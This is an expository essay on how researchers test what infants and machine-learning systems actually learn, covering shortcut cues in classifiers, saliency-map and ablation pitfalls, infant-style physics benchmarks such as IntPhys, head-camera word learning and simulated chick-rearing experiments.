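Engineers can usually establish which information a machine relies on, because they can give it thousands of trials. They have found that image classifiers often rely on shortcuts. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues studied a classifier that recognised horses in a standard collection of photographs. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a small text tag naming their source. When the researchers removed the tag from one of these pictures, the classifier no longer recognised the horse,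 and when they added the tag to a picture of a car, it labelled the car a horse.

Removing the tag showed that the classifier needed it for those pictures, and adding it showed that the tag could make the classifier answer "horse" for a picture with no horse. Ordinary testing had not revealed the shortcut because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and carried the same tags. The robot controllers that went for the familiar object when researchers asked for a different one had learned a similar shortcut, since the scene in training had always indicated which object to pick up.

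The classifier's saliency map had first drawn attention to the tag, but saliency maps can also suggest explanations that do not hold up. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how researchers had used them to explain reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. They found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of what the program had learned, and only three of the 46 came with any further evidence.

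Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations with Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose state researchers can change. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball gets behind it. A saliency map of a trained program highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the program had learned to aim there.

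If the program aims at tunnels, the bright area of the saliency map should move with the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, and in other tests moved the ball and paddle too. The tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks left and more salient when they shifted them right, so the map depended partly on where the tunnel was on the screen. The map is therefore not evidence that the program aims at tunnels in general. The program may still aim at them, because the researchers measured how the map changed, not where the program sent the ball.

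In their second game, Amidar, the player travels along passages and avoids enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Since the game is deterministic, the program might have used the score to tell how far it had got in a familiar sequence of moves. The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways:

- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
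- They fixed it at one value for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

All four changes affected how many points the program earned, usually because it died early, so its play depended on the displayed score. Yet the score remained about as salient as before, and changes in saliency were only weakly related to changes in performance (correlations of 0.04 to 0.27). The map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not how the program used it.

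The third explanation was that the program attends to enemies that come close. The researchers had formed this impression by watching the saliency maps, but in 1,000 frames of play they found no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance and its saliency. They detected a relationship for only two of the five enemies, and in opposite directions. Saliency also hardly changed when they moved enemies nearer or further away. In this case, the measurements from the 1,000 frames were enough to reject the explanation without an intervention.

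Atrey and colleagues also warn that an intervention can change more than the experimenter intends. They call such an intervention "fat-hand", a term from research on causality. For instance, moving the player's figure also changes its distance from every enemy. On Hamlin's account, Scarf and colleagues' puppet show was fat-handed too, because it changed the climber's apparent goal as well as the bounce.

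### Changing the internal state

When researchers alter a scene, they may change every part of the system that responds to it. To find out which internal information matters, they can intervene inside the network. The simplest method is ablation, in which they replace one component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and see what the system does without it.

An ablation can stop a behaviour for uninteresting reasons. If an engineer disables the component that moves the robot's arm, the robot no longer picks up the red cup, but this does not mean that the component contained the cup's colour. Activation patching is more specific. For the cup robot, it would work like this:

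1. The engineer prepares two scenes that differ only in colour. In scene A the left cup is red and the right cup is blue, and in scene B the colours are the other way round.
2. The robot processes scene A, and the engineer saves its internal activity.
3. The robot processes scene B. At one chosen place in the network, the engineer overwrites the activity with the numbers saved from scene A and lets the rest of the calculation continue.
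4. The engineer checks whether the robot now behaves as it did in scene A, and repeats the procedure for other places in the network.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot's score for reaching left minus its score for reaching right is 4 in scene A and −4 in scene B. After the patch, the difference in scene B is 2. The share of the original behaviour that the patch has restored is

(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 6/8 = 75%

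The robot now reaches for the left cup, although its camera still shows that cup as blue. Information at the patched place must therefore affect the choice. A probe cannot establish this, because it may detect a colour that the robot doesn't use, and patching that colour would restore 0%.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) changed the information available inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital, or it might simply have associated Dallas with Austin. The researchers found patterns of internal activity that corresponded to Texas, suppressed them, and put in patterns for California from another prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento",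 although the sentence still mentioned Dallas.

So the model had encoded the state and used it to find the capital. The researchers also found signs of a more direct path from Dallas to Austin alongside the one through Texas. Their result shows that the intermediate step can determine the answer, but not that it alone does so.

### Backup pathways and unfamiliar inputs

A second path like this can make an ablation misleading. Suppose the cup robot reaches for a cup if either its colour or its position marks it as the right one. In the training arrangement, the engineer could disable either the colour pathway or the position pathway, and the robot would still succeed by using the other. Someone who tested each pathway separately would conclude that neither matters, even though the robot fails when both are disabled.

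Real networks have similar backup components. Wang, Variengien and colleagues, in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), studied how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They identified components that copy the name "Mary" into the answer. When they disabled these components, the model's preference for the right name fell by only about 5%, because other components that had contributed little before compensated. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component was unused. Disabling several components together helps, but there are soon too many combinations to test them all.

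The opposite mistake can happen when an intervention produces a state the system has never encountered. Many saliency maps are made by blurring or masking part of a picture and measuring how the network's output changes. But a blurred ball never appears in the video game Breakout, so a network's response to one may be poor evidence of how it plays. For this reason, Atrey and colleagues changed the game's state instead, so that the game itself would draw the altered picture.

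Even this did not entirely solve the problem, because a countdown from 3,000 in Amidar is unusual for a program trained with a score that always rose from zero. The program may have played worse because it relied on the score, or because the unfamiliar digits disturbed its processing in some other way. The fixed score is a better test in this respect because it stayed between 0 and 200, though a score that never changes is also unusual.

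Internal interventions carry the same risk. If a component's output always lies between 5 and 7, setting it to zero removes its information but also sends an extreme value to everything downstream. Replacing the output with its average disrupts the network less, and patching in activity from another real scene disrupts it less still, although the resulting mix of old and new activity may never occur in a real scene. Engineers can compare the effect with that of an equally large change to a part of the network that should not matter. If both changes stop the robot from picking up the cup, both probably just disrupted the network.

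The robot with loose preferences in the first example raises a similar difficulty. A learner that sees a red cup on the right for the first time has to choose, and its choice shows how it extends what it has learned to a new arrangement. But it may have used colour and position together on every training trial.

### Can a learner check itself?

For all these experiments, someone has to suspect a particular cue and design a test for it. A system that tested its own knowledge might save the observer some of this work. In *Some Basic Principles of Developmental Robotics*, Stoytchev (2009) builds on the verification principle, which the AI researcher Richard Sutton put forward in 2001. According to this principle, an AI system can acquire and maintain knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself.

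Sutton gave a practical reason in *Self Verification, The Key to AI* (2001), arguing that if a system cannot tell whether it is working properly, a person has to judge this and make the necessary changes. He did not think self-checking would be easy. In another essay, Sutton (2001) noted that saying there is a book on the table takes few words, but specifying even some of the sights and sensations that would confirm it takes a great deal of detail.

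Stoytchev gives the example of a robot that avoids obstacles. Programmers of such robots usually assume that anything close to the distance sensor is an obstacle, so an outdoor robot with a laser range finder treats grass like steel rods. The robot cannot discover the mistake because the assumption is hidden in its code. Stoytchev would let the robot drive slowly into the object to find out whether the object gives way.

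In his account, a robot verifies something by pairing an action with its outcome. A single success could be luck, so the robot repeats the action in similar conditions and estimates how reliably the outcome follows. It can learn about its own body this way by measuring the usual delay between a motor command and movement in its camera image. Anything that moves after that delay is probably part of its body.

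The principle only partly helps with the two cups. If the robot predicts that reaching left will get it the correct cup, it can test this prediction a hundred times in the training arrangement and succeed every time, even though it relies on a shortcut. Repeated tests can reveal a coincidence that holds on only some trials, but not one that holds on every trial.

Unlike a classifier that only receives pictures, a robot that can move the cups could run the engineer's conflict trial itself. It could swap the cups, reach left again and discover that it now has the wrong one. But it would need some reason to try. Stoytchev proposes that a robot should explore whatever it can verify moderately well and lose interest in what it can verify perfectly. A rule that has never failed would then be one of the last things the robot tested, even if the rule is a shortcut.

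The robot also needs an outcome that depends on which cup it chooses. If it receives the same reward for either cup, swapping them teaches it nothing about which one its trainer meant. It can also check only what its sensors detect. Stoytchev points out that a robot without colour vision cannot learn what red means, so it could not find out that it had failed to use the colour. The verification principle is a proposal about how to build robots, and he offers it as a postulate, not an experimental finding.

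Self-checking could therefore spare the observer much routine work, such as noticing that a gripper has slipped or that a familiar action no longer has its usual effect. If the robot kept a record of its tests, the observer could also see which arrangements it had and had not tried. But these tests show only whether the robot's rule works in the situations it meets, not whether the rule uses the intended information. If a shortcut works as well as the intended rule in those situations, the robot will find no failure, so someone who knows what it was meant to learn has to move the cups to find out which rule it is using.

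## Infant tests and infant experience given to machines

Researchers have compared infants and machines directly by giving machines tests designed for infants, or by training machines on what a young learner saw and heard. The results can mislead in both cases. A machine may pass an infant test by using information that an infant would ignore, or fail after infant-like training because it lacked something else the infant had. An observer therefore has to check which conditions the researchers matched and which they left different.

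### Surprise without looking time

A neural network has no looking time to measure, so Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018) needed a substitute in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*. Their network processed short simulated videos. Before each frame, it computed a prior, a probability distribution over hidden variables describing the scene, from the earlier frames alone. After the frame, it computed a posterior that included the new frame. The researchers defined the network's surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which is also the measure of information gain in models of infant looking. They chose it because earlier work had found that it predicts how long people look.

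The tests used pairs of possible and impossible videos to cover five concepts. In the impossible videos, a hidden object vanished; an object changed colour, shape or position behind a screen; a ball passed behind two pillars without appearing in the gap; a block fell through a container and the floor; or a container moved and left its contents behind.

The test with the vanishing object resembles the drawbridge experiment. A plank falls towards the floor, and the videos combine two beginnings with two endings:

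| Beginning | Plank ends propped up | Plank ends flat |
|---|---|---|
| Cube on the floor | Possible | Impossible |
| Empty floor | Impossible | Possible |

Suppose flat planks are harder for a network to predict, so its surprise is one unit higher for them, whatever came before. The impossible video then scores one unit higher than the possible one in the first row and one unit lower in the second, so the average difference is zero. A network can get a positive average only by relating the ending to the beginning, which requires memory because the change always happens out of sight.

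The training videos could have introduced another bias. If the plank had always landed on the cube, the network might have reacted to a flat plank simply because the scene was new. Piloto and colleagues therefore included videos in which the plank fell flat for ordinary reasons, such as the cube standing elsewhere.

They trained a separate network on each concept and tested it on 8,000 pairs. For all five concepts, surprise was higher on average for the impossible videos, although individual pairs varied a lot. When they trained one network on all five concepts, the effect disappeared for containers. They also turned the network's predictions back into pictures. In one impossible video, the plank sank to the floor, but the predicted frames still showed it resting on the cube. This is good evidence that the network had kept information about the hidden cube and used it to predict what came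 next.

The effect extended to some new scenes. When the researchers added a third pillar between the two familiar ones, the network trained only on the pillar videos still produced more surprise for the impossible version, but the network trained on all five concepts did not do so reliably.

Piloto and colleagues followed the logic of the infant experiments closely, but their network's training differed from an infant's experience. For each concept, the network trained on 100,000 ordinary videos and 100,000 controls, all from the same simulator as the test, whereas an infant in the drawbridge experiment has to apply what it learned at home to an unfamiliar apparatus. The study shows that a fairly general network can learn these regularities from enough examples, which some researchers had doubted. It doesn't show that infants learn them in the same way.

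### What a very simple model can explain

In Baillargeon's car experiment, infants looked longer when a car reappeared from behind a screen even though a box had been standing on its track. In *Visual Expectations in Infants*, Schlesinger and Casey compared infants with a simulated viewer that had no memory of earlier frames and made no predictions, so it had no expectations about the car. The viewer, a model Schlesinger had used before, had a small region of sharp vision. During training it watched the event without the box, and its reward was the share of the car visible in that region.

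The researchers then showed it the possible and impossible events and recorded how it divided its gaze between the left, centre and right of the display. Overall, it looked most at the centre and least at the left. It looked more at the centre during the impossible event and more at the left during the possible one.

Twenty 6-month-olds watched a real version with a car and a ramp. An experimenter secretly moved the box while the car was behind the screen. The infants favoured the three regions in the same order as the model. They also looked longer at the impossible event, as in the original experiment, but this difference came from the infants who saw that event first. Those infants looked longer at the centre, as the model predicted, and also at the right, which it did not predict.

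A model without memory can reproduce part of the infants' behaviour, so an observer who saw only that an infant's gaze differed between the two events could not conclude that the infant remembered the box. But the model's success doesn't show that infants lack such memories, because two learners can produce the same pattern for different reasons.

The central result is also weaker because Schlesinger and Casey measured the model's gaze as shares of its total fixations but the infants' gaze in seconds. Infants who watch an event for longer tend to spend more seconds on several parts of it, so the extra time at the centre and right may only reflect longer looking overall. The model does not control how long it watches, so it does not directly explain why infants watched longer.

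Schlesinger and Casey proposed a better test, in which the box has a hole large enough for the car, so both events are possible. If infants respond to physical impossibility, they should look equally long wherever the box stands. If they respond to a conspicuous object in the car's path, as the model does, they should still look longer when the box is on the track.

### The near-perfect scores on IntPhys

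Newer models learn from ordinary videos instead of simulated planks and pillars. V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta, converts patches of video into lists of numbers and learns to predict the numbers for missing parts, so it doesn't have to predict every pixel. In an infant-style test, researchers give it the start of an event and measure the gap between the numbers it predicts and those it computes from the actual continuation. They call this gap surprise. For each pair of possible and impossible videos, they count the model as correct if the gap is larger for the impossible one.

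IntPhys is a collection of simulated scenes for such tests. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) reported in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* that V-JEPA matched or beat people on the private IntPhys test set. People had chosen the wrong video in 10% to 40% of pairs, depending on the condition. One version of V-JEPA scored 98.3% on IntPhys without training on its scenes.

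A flaw in the videos weakens that result, which looked like strong evidence that a machine can pick up an infant's grasp of physics just by watching. The designers made each impossible video by joining the beginning of one computer rendering to the end of another. Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, found that the renderings contain slightly different noise, of one or two grey levels out of 255, so the noise changes at the join. If the join comes while a screen hides the objects, the noise can change seconds before the screen falls and reveals anything odd.

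A simple detector finds the first frame where two paired videos differ, then picks the video whose background changes more at that point. It does not represent objects or motion, but it picked the impossible video in 99.8% of 6,480 pairs.

The researchers then repaired the videos by making the noise continuous across the join. They tested several V-JEPA models and their own models, including AVJ-WM, which predicts both sight and sound but received only the pictures here. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right:

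| Model | Original IntPhys | Repaired IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2, "huge" version | 87.3 | 69.4 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2, "giant" version | 64.3 | 64.7 | 51.8 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4 | 64.6 | 47.2 |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4 | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| Noise detector | 99.8 | not tested | not tested |

Most of the highest scores fell by 20 to 30 points, so the models had apparently been reacting to the splice. This is the same kind of shortcut as the text tag on the horse photographs. It also explains how a model could outdo people, who are unlikely to notice a change of one grey level. IntPhys had crossed the beginnings and endings of its videos to prevent this sort of mistake, which balanced what the scenes showed but still left a splice in every impossible video.

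The remaining performance is well above chance, since random guessing on this many pairs would score within about 1.2 points of 50%. It also varies with the type of violation. The huge version of V-JEPA 2 got 83.4% of the repaired pairs right when the violation concerned continuous movement, but only 52.6% when an object changed shape.

### IntPhys 2 and the human baseline

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) had already built a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene again has four videos. For example, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick in the way, and either changes course or keeps going.

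People rated the videos one at a time, after seeing ten that were all possible. The majority verdict of three people was right for 96.44% of the main set and 92.44% of a held-out set, whose answers the researchers did not release. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.51% and 56.40% on these sets, although it had the easier task of comparing two matched videos. The 57.51% is slightly inflated because it is the best result from many settings. When Villar-Corrales and colleagues chose the settings using separate videos, V-JEPA 2 scored 53.8%, which is within the range expected from guessing on 506 pairs.

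General-purpose models that answer questions about video have improved much faster. In 2025 the best one that Bordes and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 55.63% on the main set of IntPhys 2. By November 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 77.4% and Gemini-4 Argon 74.6%, according to figures that Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite from the Center for AI Safety. These models judge each video on its own, as people do. They are still well behind people, but failure on IntPhys 2 is now limited to models that researchers score by their prediction error.

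The human figures come from annotators who followed written instructions, so they do not show how a 6-month-old would perform. An infant might fail to follow the moving camera or look away at the crucial moment.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues also made a test that requires both sight and sound. In one version, the model hears a series of drum strikes and chooses between two silent videos, one with the same number of strikes and one with a different number. Each sound fits one video and each video fits one sound, so a model that uses just one of them can only guess. The design therefore controls which information the model uses more tightly than a test with pictures only. Across the scenarios that require no learning from an earlier clip, the group's JEP-AV model averaged 65.5% and Gemini-4 Argon 65.3%. People scored between 84% and 99%.

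### Is prediction error surprise?

A prediction error can be large simply because something is hard to predict. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested this with a falling ball. The ball drops towards either a solid platform or a gap, then either stops at that height or keeps falling:

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
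|---|---|---|
| Above a platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Above a gap | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2 had a larger average error when the ball stopped, in both rows. Researchers who used only the gap could have concluded that the model expects unsupported objects to fall, and those who used only the platform could have concluded that it expects solid objects to pass through each other. The model was responding to the ball's movement, perhaps because a sudden stop is harder to predict than a continuing fall.

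They also used separate scenes to set a threshold for the error, and classified every video above it as impossible. This gave 80.7% accuracy over the gap and 27.1% over the platform. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos, including every one in which the ball landed on the platform. In another experiment, with a smaller version of the model and a different way of computing the error, videos frozen on a single frame usually produced larger errors than the moving originals.

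The model does encode some information about what is possible. Hristov and colleagues trained simple probes on its internal activity for IntPhys 2 videos, and the probes distinguished possible from impossible events with 57.9% accuracy. Probes for the videos' visual appearance, with four options, were 97.7% accurate. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports roughly 55% to 68% for physics probes on several kinds of video model. So a model with a low surprise score may still encode this information. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) adds that even a good benchmark score may come from a general sensitivity to how scenes change over time.

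The kinds of control that rule out simpler explanations of infants' looking also work for machines. Anyone who interprets a model's error as surprise at a physically impossible event should at least show that the error is higher for that event than for a possible event with the same movement.

### Words from an infant's point of view

In the second kind of comparison, researchers give a machine the infant's experience. For *A Computational Model of Early Word Learning*, Tsutsui, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) recorded 34 children aged 15 to 24 months, wearing head cameras and eye trackers, as they played with a parent and 24 toys. Parents named a toy 1,459 times in 212 minutes. For each naming, the researchers took three seconds of the child's video, starting when the parent began the sentence. They kept the picture sharp where the child was looking and blurred it increasingly towards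 the edges, as in human vision.

They trained a neural network to link each name with these frames, then tested it on 3,072 clean photographs of the toys. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time, since there were 24 possible names. The results depended heavily on what the children had been doing when they heard the name:

| Training data | Correct names |
|---|---|
| Child looked mainly at one object (750 events) | 30.53% |
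| Child divided its attention (709 events) | 23.26% |
| Child looked mainly at the named object (298 events) | 39.27% |
| Child looked mainly at a different object (298 events) | 8.42% |

Sustained attention seems to help (first two rows), but mostly when the child attends to the named toy (last two rows). The network learned more from looks at the named object than from all the sustained looks together, even with fewer than half as many events. An observer who recorded only how long a child looked would miss this difference.

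When the child's attention was sustained, the network also scored higher if the named toy looked large (24.27%) than if it looked small (12.18%), so toddlers' habit of holding toys close to their faces probably improves the data. The network learned more from the children's views than from the parents' views of the same play, scoring 16.12% versus 8.32% with 200 naming events.

Tsutsui and colleagues matched infants' view, their gaze and the moment of naming unusually well. But they used a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it did not learn to see from infants' video. Human coders had also transcribed the speech and picked out the sentences that named a toy. Because the researchers blurred whatever the child was not looking at, they partly built in the advantage of looking at the named toy.

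The results show that the children's cameras and eye trackers captured enough information to link names with toys, at least for a network with this head start, but not that the children used that information. The researchers did not test which names the children learned, so it is unknown whether the network and the children learned the same words.

*Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removed some of this help. The researchers used 61 hours of head-camera video from one child aged 6 to 25 months. Their network learned to match frames with whatever an adult was saying at the time, including sentences that named nothing in view. Its vision component was also trained only on this child's recordings. Given a word and four pictures from the recordings, the network chose the right picture 61.6% of the time, compared with 25%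 for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the sentences among the frames, its performance fell almost to chance, so it had relied on words and images occurring together.

On photographs of unfamiliar examples against a white background, the network scored only about 35%, so some of its success depended on the particular cups and balls in this child's home. The network also received the words as written text, already separated, and could not point at things or ask about them. The study shows that a learner without built-in knowledge of objects could extract some word meanings from a small part of one child's experience, but not whether the child learned those words that way.

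### Physics from head cameras

Researchers have also asked whether this kind of video teaches machines what infants seem to know about objects. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, Legris and colleagues (2025) trained a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, the same collection Vong and colleagues used, which contains about 472 hours of video from three children. The model did poorly on IntPhys 2.

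In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) trained a model on BabyView, a larger collection with about 868 hours of video from infants and young children aged 6 to 36 months. An infant awake for ten hours a day would see that much in its first three months. The model still scored close to 50% on Physical Concepts, a later set of tests in the style of Piloto's, and in the mid-50s on the original IntPhys.

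Most studies average a model's error over the whole picture. To check whether the error occurred where the violation did, Xu and Cai marked the patches of video in which each violation became visible, such as the spot where a missing ball should have been. They then compared the error in those patches with the usual average.

The two measures often disagreed. For an early version of the BabyView model, 47 of 150 pairs were correct on both measures and 60 on neither. Another 24 were correct only in the marked patches, and 19 only in the overall average. In those 19 cases, the model got credit for errors that fell elsewhere in the video. The SAYCam model had seemed rather good at tests of continuous movement, with about 80% correct, but it got only 54% in the marked patches.

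Agreement between the measures does not prove understanding either. They agreed on about 89% of pairs before the model was trained, because it could be wrong on both. Agreement fell to about 59% during training and returned to 89% by the end, while accuracy stayed near chance. For the pairs the model got right, though, the size of the error in the marked patches grew with training.

These experiments cannot establish whether infants need more than vision to learn physics. The BabyView model processed about 2.7 million short clips, counting repeats, while one of the better models in the comparison processed about 276 million and had an encoder roughly seven times as large. Nobody varied only the source of the video. The poor results show that this model, with this amount of training, did not learn to produce the expected errors, but the recordings could still contain the necessary information.

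### The same surroundings and the same test

Recorded video fixes what the learner sees, so a machine trained on it cannot choose to look at something else. In *SEDRo*, Pothula, Mondol and colleagues (2020) designed a simulated world where an artificial infant can act for itself, from the womb to the age of 12 months. The infant has blurred vision for its first three months, muscles that strengthen over time and 2,110 touch sensors, and the world includes a simulated mother. Researchers can give the infant simulated versions of infant tests. In one, a rod moves behind a box, and the infant sees either one whole rod or two pieces when the box is gone. The paper describes the design and the tests needed for a full comparison.

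Researchers can match experience much more closely with animals than with human infants. Newly hatched chicks imprint on a conspicuous object they see early in life and stay close to it. In a controlled-rearing experiment, chicks grow up in a chamber where they see a single object, so the researchers know almost everything the chicks have seen. They can then show each chick that object from a new angle beside an unfamiliar object and record which one it approaches.

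In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) rebuilt such chambers in a video-game engine. They moved a simulated chick through them, recorded what it would have seen and trained neural networks on those images. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise the object from new angles. This contradicts the idea that such networks always need far more visual experience than a young animal. But the tests differed somewhat, because the researchers used a classifier trained on labelled examples to read the answer from the networks' internal activity, while the chicks had to walk to the right object without any labels.

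Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, matched the test more closely. Their agents moved around the virtual chamber themselves, with curiosity as their reward. They came to prefer the object they had grown up with, much as chicks do. Nearly all the chicks also recognised their object from new angles, but the agents tended to recognise it only from familiar ones.

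The two studies used different learning methods, so they do not contradict each other. The networks in the first study only had to encode the object in a form that a classifier could use, while the agents in the second had to use what they encoded to decide where to go. The chicks and the agents grew up in matching surroundings, so the agents probably did not fail because they had different things to see. They may have sampled their surroundings differently as they moved, or lacked something that a chick's brain has at hatching.

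## Differences that limit the comparison with infants

The virtual agents grew up in the same surroundings as the chicks but recognised their object less flexibly. Human infants and machines usually differ much more, in their senses, bodies, upbringing and the ways an observer can test them. Each difference makes some conclusions about infants unsafe to apply to machines, though others still hold.

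### The case for the comparison

Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Cusack (2020), in *The Next Big Thing(s) in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, call infants the closest biological parallel to machines that learn without labels. Infants have to find patterns in sights and sounds that nobody has sorted for them, and they need relatively few examples. Infants and these machines also pose similar problems for observers, since neither reliably reports what information it used and both choose part of their input.

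Researchers who study infants have long practised finding simple explanations for impressive behaviour. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, recommends their methods for studying language models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell does too, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her lecture at a 2025 machine-learning conference. One of her examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof. An investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then found that Hans failed if he could not see the questioner's face or if the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been reading people's expressions to tell when to stop tapping.

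Pfungst removed one source of information at a time, a method that works with any learner and did not require a theory of how horses think. Linking hypotheses are harder to carry over from infants to machines, since a machine's prediction error may not mean the same thing as an infant's long look. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) similarly consider controlled experiments an excellent foundation for studying language models, but warn that conclusions from human experiments also depend on assumptions about how human minds work.

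### What a look costs

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) points out that human vision is sharp only in the centre, while a digital image may be equally sharp everywhere. An infant who looks at one toy sees the others poorly and uses up time it could have spent looking at them. The RANCH model represents what the infant gives up as the value of looking elsewhere.

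When a robot has a fixed wide-angle camera, an observer cannot infer its interest in an object from how long the object is in view. If an infant looks at a cup for seven of ten seconds and at a bowl for the other three, this is some evidence of a preference, because the infant could not look at the bowl while looking at the cup. The robot might record both objects in all 300 frames over the same ten seconds, so recording the cup takes no time away from recording the bowl. Its program also typically does the same amount of computation for every frame.

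A machine's gaze is informative if the machine has to give something up to look. One simulated robot could see only a quarter of the spheres in its room, so it had to turn away from some to watch others, and its gaze showed what it was rewarded for watching.

Some language models can spend more or less computation on the same question, which is a little like an infant looking at something for longer. Millière and Rathkopf tested one such model on a sentence about someone who made lamps by putting glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. The model had to identify what was too big. It favoured "jars" after a few processing steps, but "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more. The experimenters controlled the number of steps, so a long computation did not indicate interest. But if they had stopped early, they would have underestimated the model, just as a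 researcher can underestimate an infant who has had too little time with a picture.

### Different senses

Changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image classifier give a completely different answer. Some researchers concluded that these networks process images very differently from humans. Firestone objects that people may never have received the information, since some of the changes are too small to alter anything on an ordinary display. Elsayed and colleagues tested the role of the eye by designing changes to fool networks that first passed each picture through a model of the human retina. When they altered a picture of a cat so that these networks classified it as a dog, people who saw it briefly tended to call it a dog too. In this case, at least part of the apparent difference in processing came from the eye.

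Extra information can also help a machine succeed in an unintended way, as the noise in the IntPhys videos did. Mitchell's group found a subtler case in puzzles where the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. People saw the colours, while the AI models received a number for each one, such as 8 for light blue. For one puzzle, Google's Gemini proposed a rule based on numerical properties of these codes, which people looking at the colours could not have used.

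The models did much worse when they received the same puzzles as pictures. In some cases they still stated the right rule but could not apply it, for example because they got the size of the grid wrong. An observer who saw only their incorrect answer would have concluded that the models had missed the rule.

Before comparing how a machine and a person reason, an observer has to establish what information each of them received. Their answers may differ only because their information did, and they may also reach the same answer from different information. If the experimenter filters the input so that both get the same information and they still respond differently, the cause must lie in how they process it or how they respond.

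### Bodies, biases and motives

Newborns prefer to look at patterns with more detail in the upper half, and within months this becomes a preference for faces. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues list the early preference among the few newborn biases that researchers generally agree on. Newborns also prefer some aspect of the way living things move. They prefer speech to other sounds too, although what they heard in the womb may have contributed to that preference.

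A robot might turn towards faces as reliably as a 3-month-old does, but for a different reason, such as engineers rewarding it for doing so or training it on images full of people. Similar gaze is therefore poor evidence of a similar learning process. It does show that both can tell faces from the other things in view, if the observer has ruled out simpler cues such as brightness.

An infant's physical development also changes what it can learn from. A newborn mostly sees what its caregivers bring into view. A crawling infant sees a lot of floor, and a walking infant fetches distant objects and often takes them to its mother. Dupoux and colleagues mention the idea that blurry vision and coarse muscle control act as a kind of curriculum, because they leave a newborn with less to work out at once.

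Engineers can give a machine developmental stages like an infant's. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues cite research in which networks generalised better if their training began with blurred pictures. Johnston (2023), in *The Construction of Reality in an AI*, describes a method by Lee and colleagues in which a robot starts with restricted senses and movements. When the robot has nothing new left to learn, the program lifts one of the restrictions. If a machine without such stages fails to learn something that infants learn, the missing stages may be the reason. If adding stages helps the machine, only experiments with infants can show whether infants benefit in the same way.

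Infants get tired and upset, and they learn more when they are excited. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* notes that an algorithm does not tire, so researchers can repeat a test many times. If a robot gradually stops looking at a toy, the observer does not have to rule out fatigue as the explanation.

Motivation is a more serious problem. An infant who has seen someone hide a toy usually wants it back, but a robot has no reason to look for a hidden ball unless its program makes the ball worth finding. Millière and Rathkopf mention a similar problem with the mirror test, in which researchers mark an animal's body and see whether the animal uses a mirror to remove the mark. An animal may recognise itself but not care about the mark. Researchers who compare how different species learn from rewards therefore vary the reward, and Firestone's examples are water for rodents,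 stickers for children and money for adults. A robot's failure to search is evidence about its memory only if it was able to search and had an incentive comparable to the infant's.

### Upbringing

Caregivers spend months adapting to one infant. In the cup-nesting videos, a father stopped and shook the cup because his son had looked away. Engineers also select what a machine learns from, but they usually prepare the material in advance rather than adjusting it second by second.

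Head-camera video records interactions that a caregiver timed to suit the child, not the machine later trained on the video. A machine that learns less from it than the child did is therefore not necessarily a worse learner. Success is easier to interpret. The network that learned to match words with pictures from one child's recordings had no caregiver responding to it, so a learner can acquire this ability without one, though children may still depend on their caregivers' responses. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, similarly warn against confusing a mechanism that is sufficient for a task with one that is necessary.

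### Copies, resets and an open interior

Engineers can copy and reset a robot's program, so they can test it repeatedly and draw conclusions about that individual machine, whereas looking times rarely support conclusions about an individual infant. But all the copies are the same learner. To draw conclusions about all networks of a certain design, engineers have to train several from different starting points, just as infant researchers recruit many infants.

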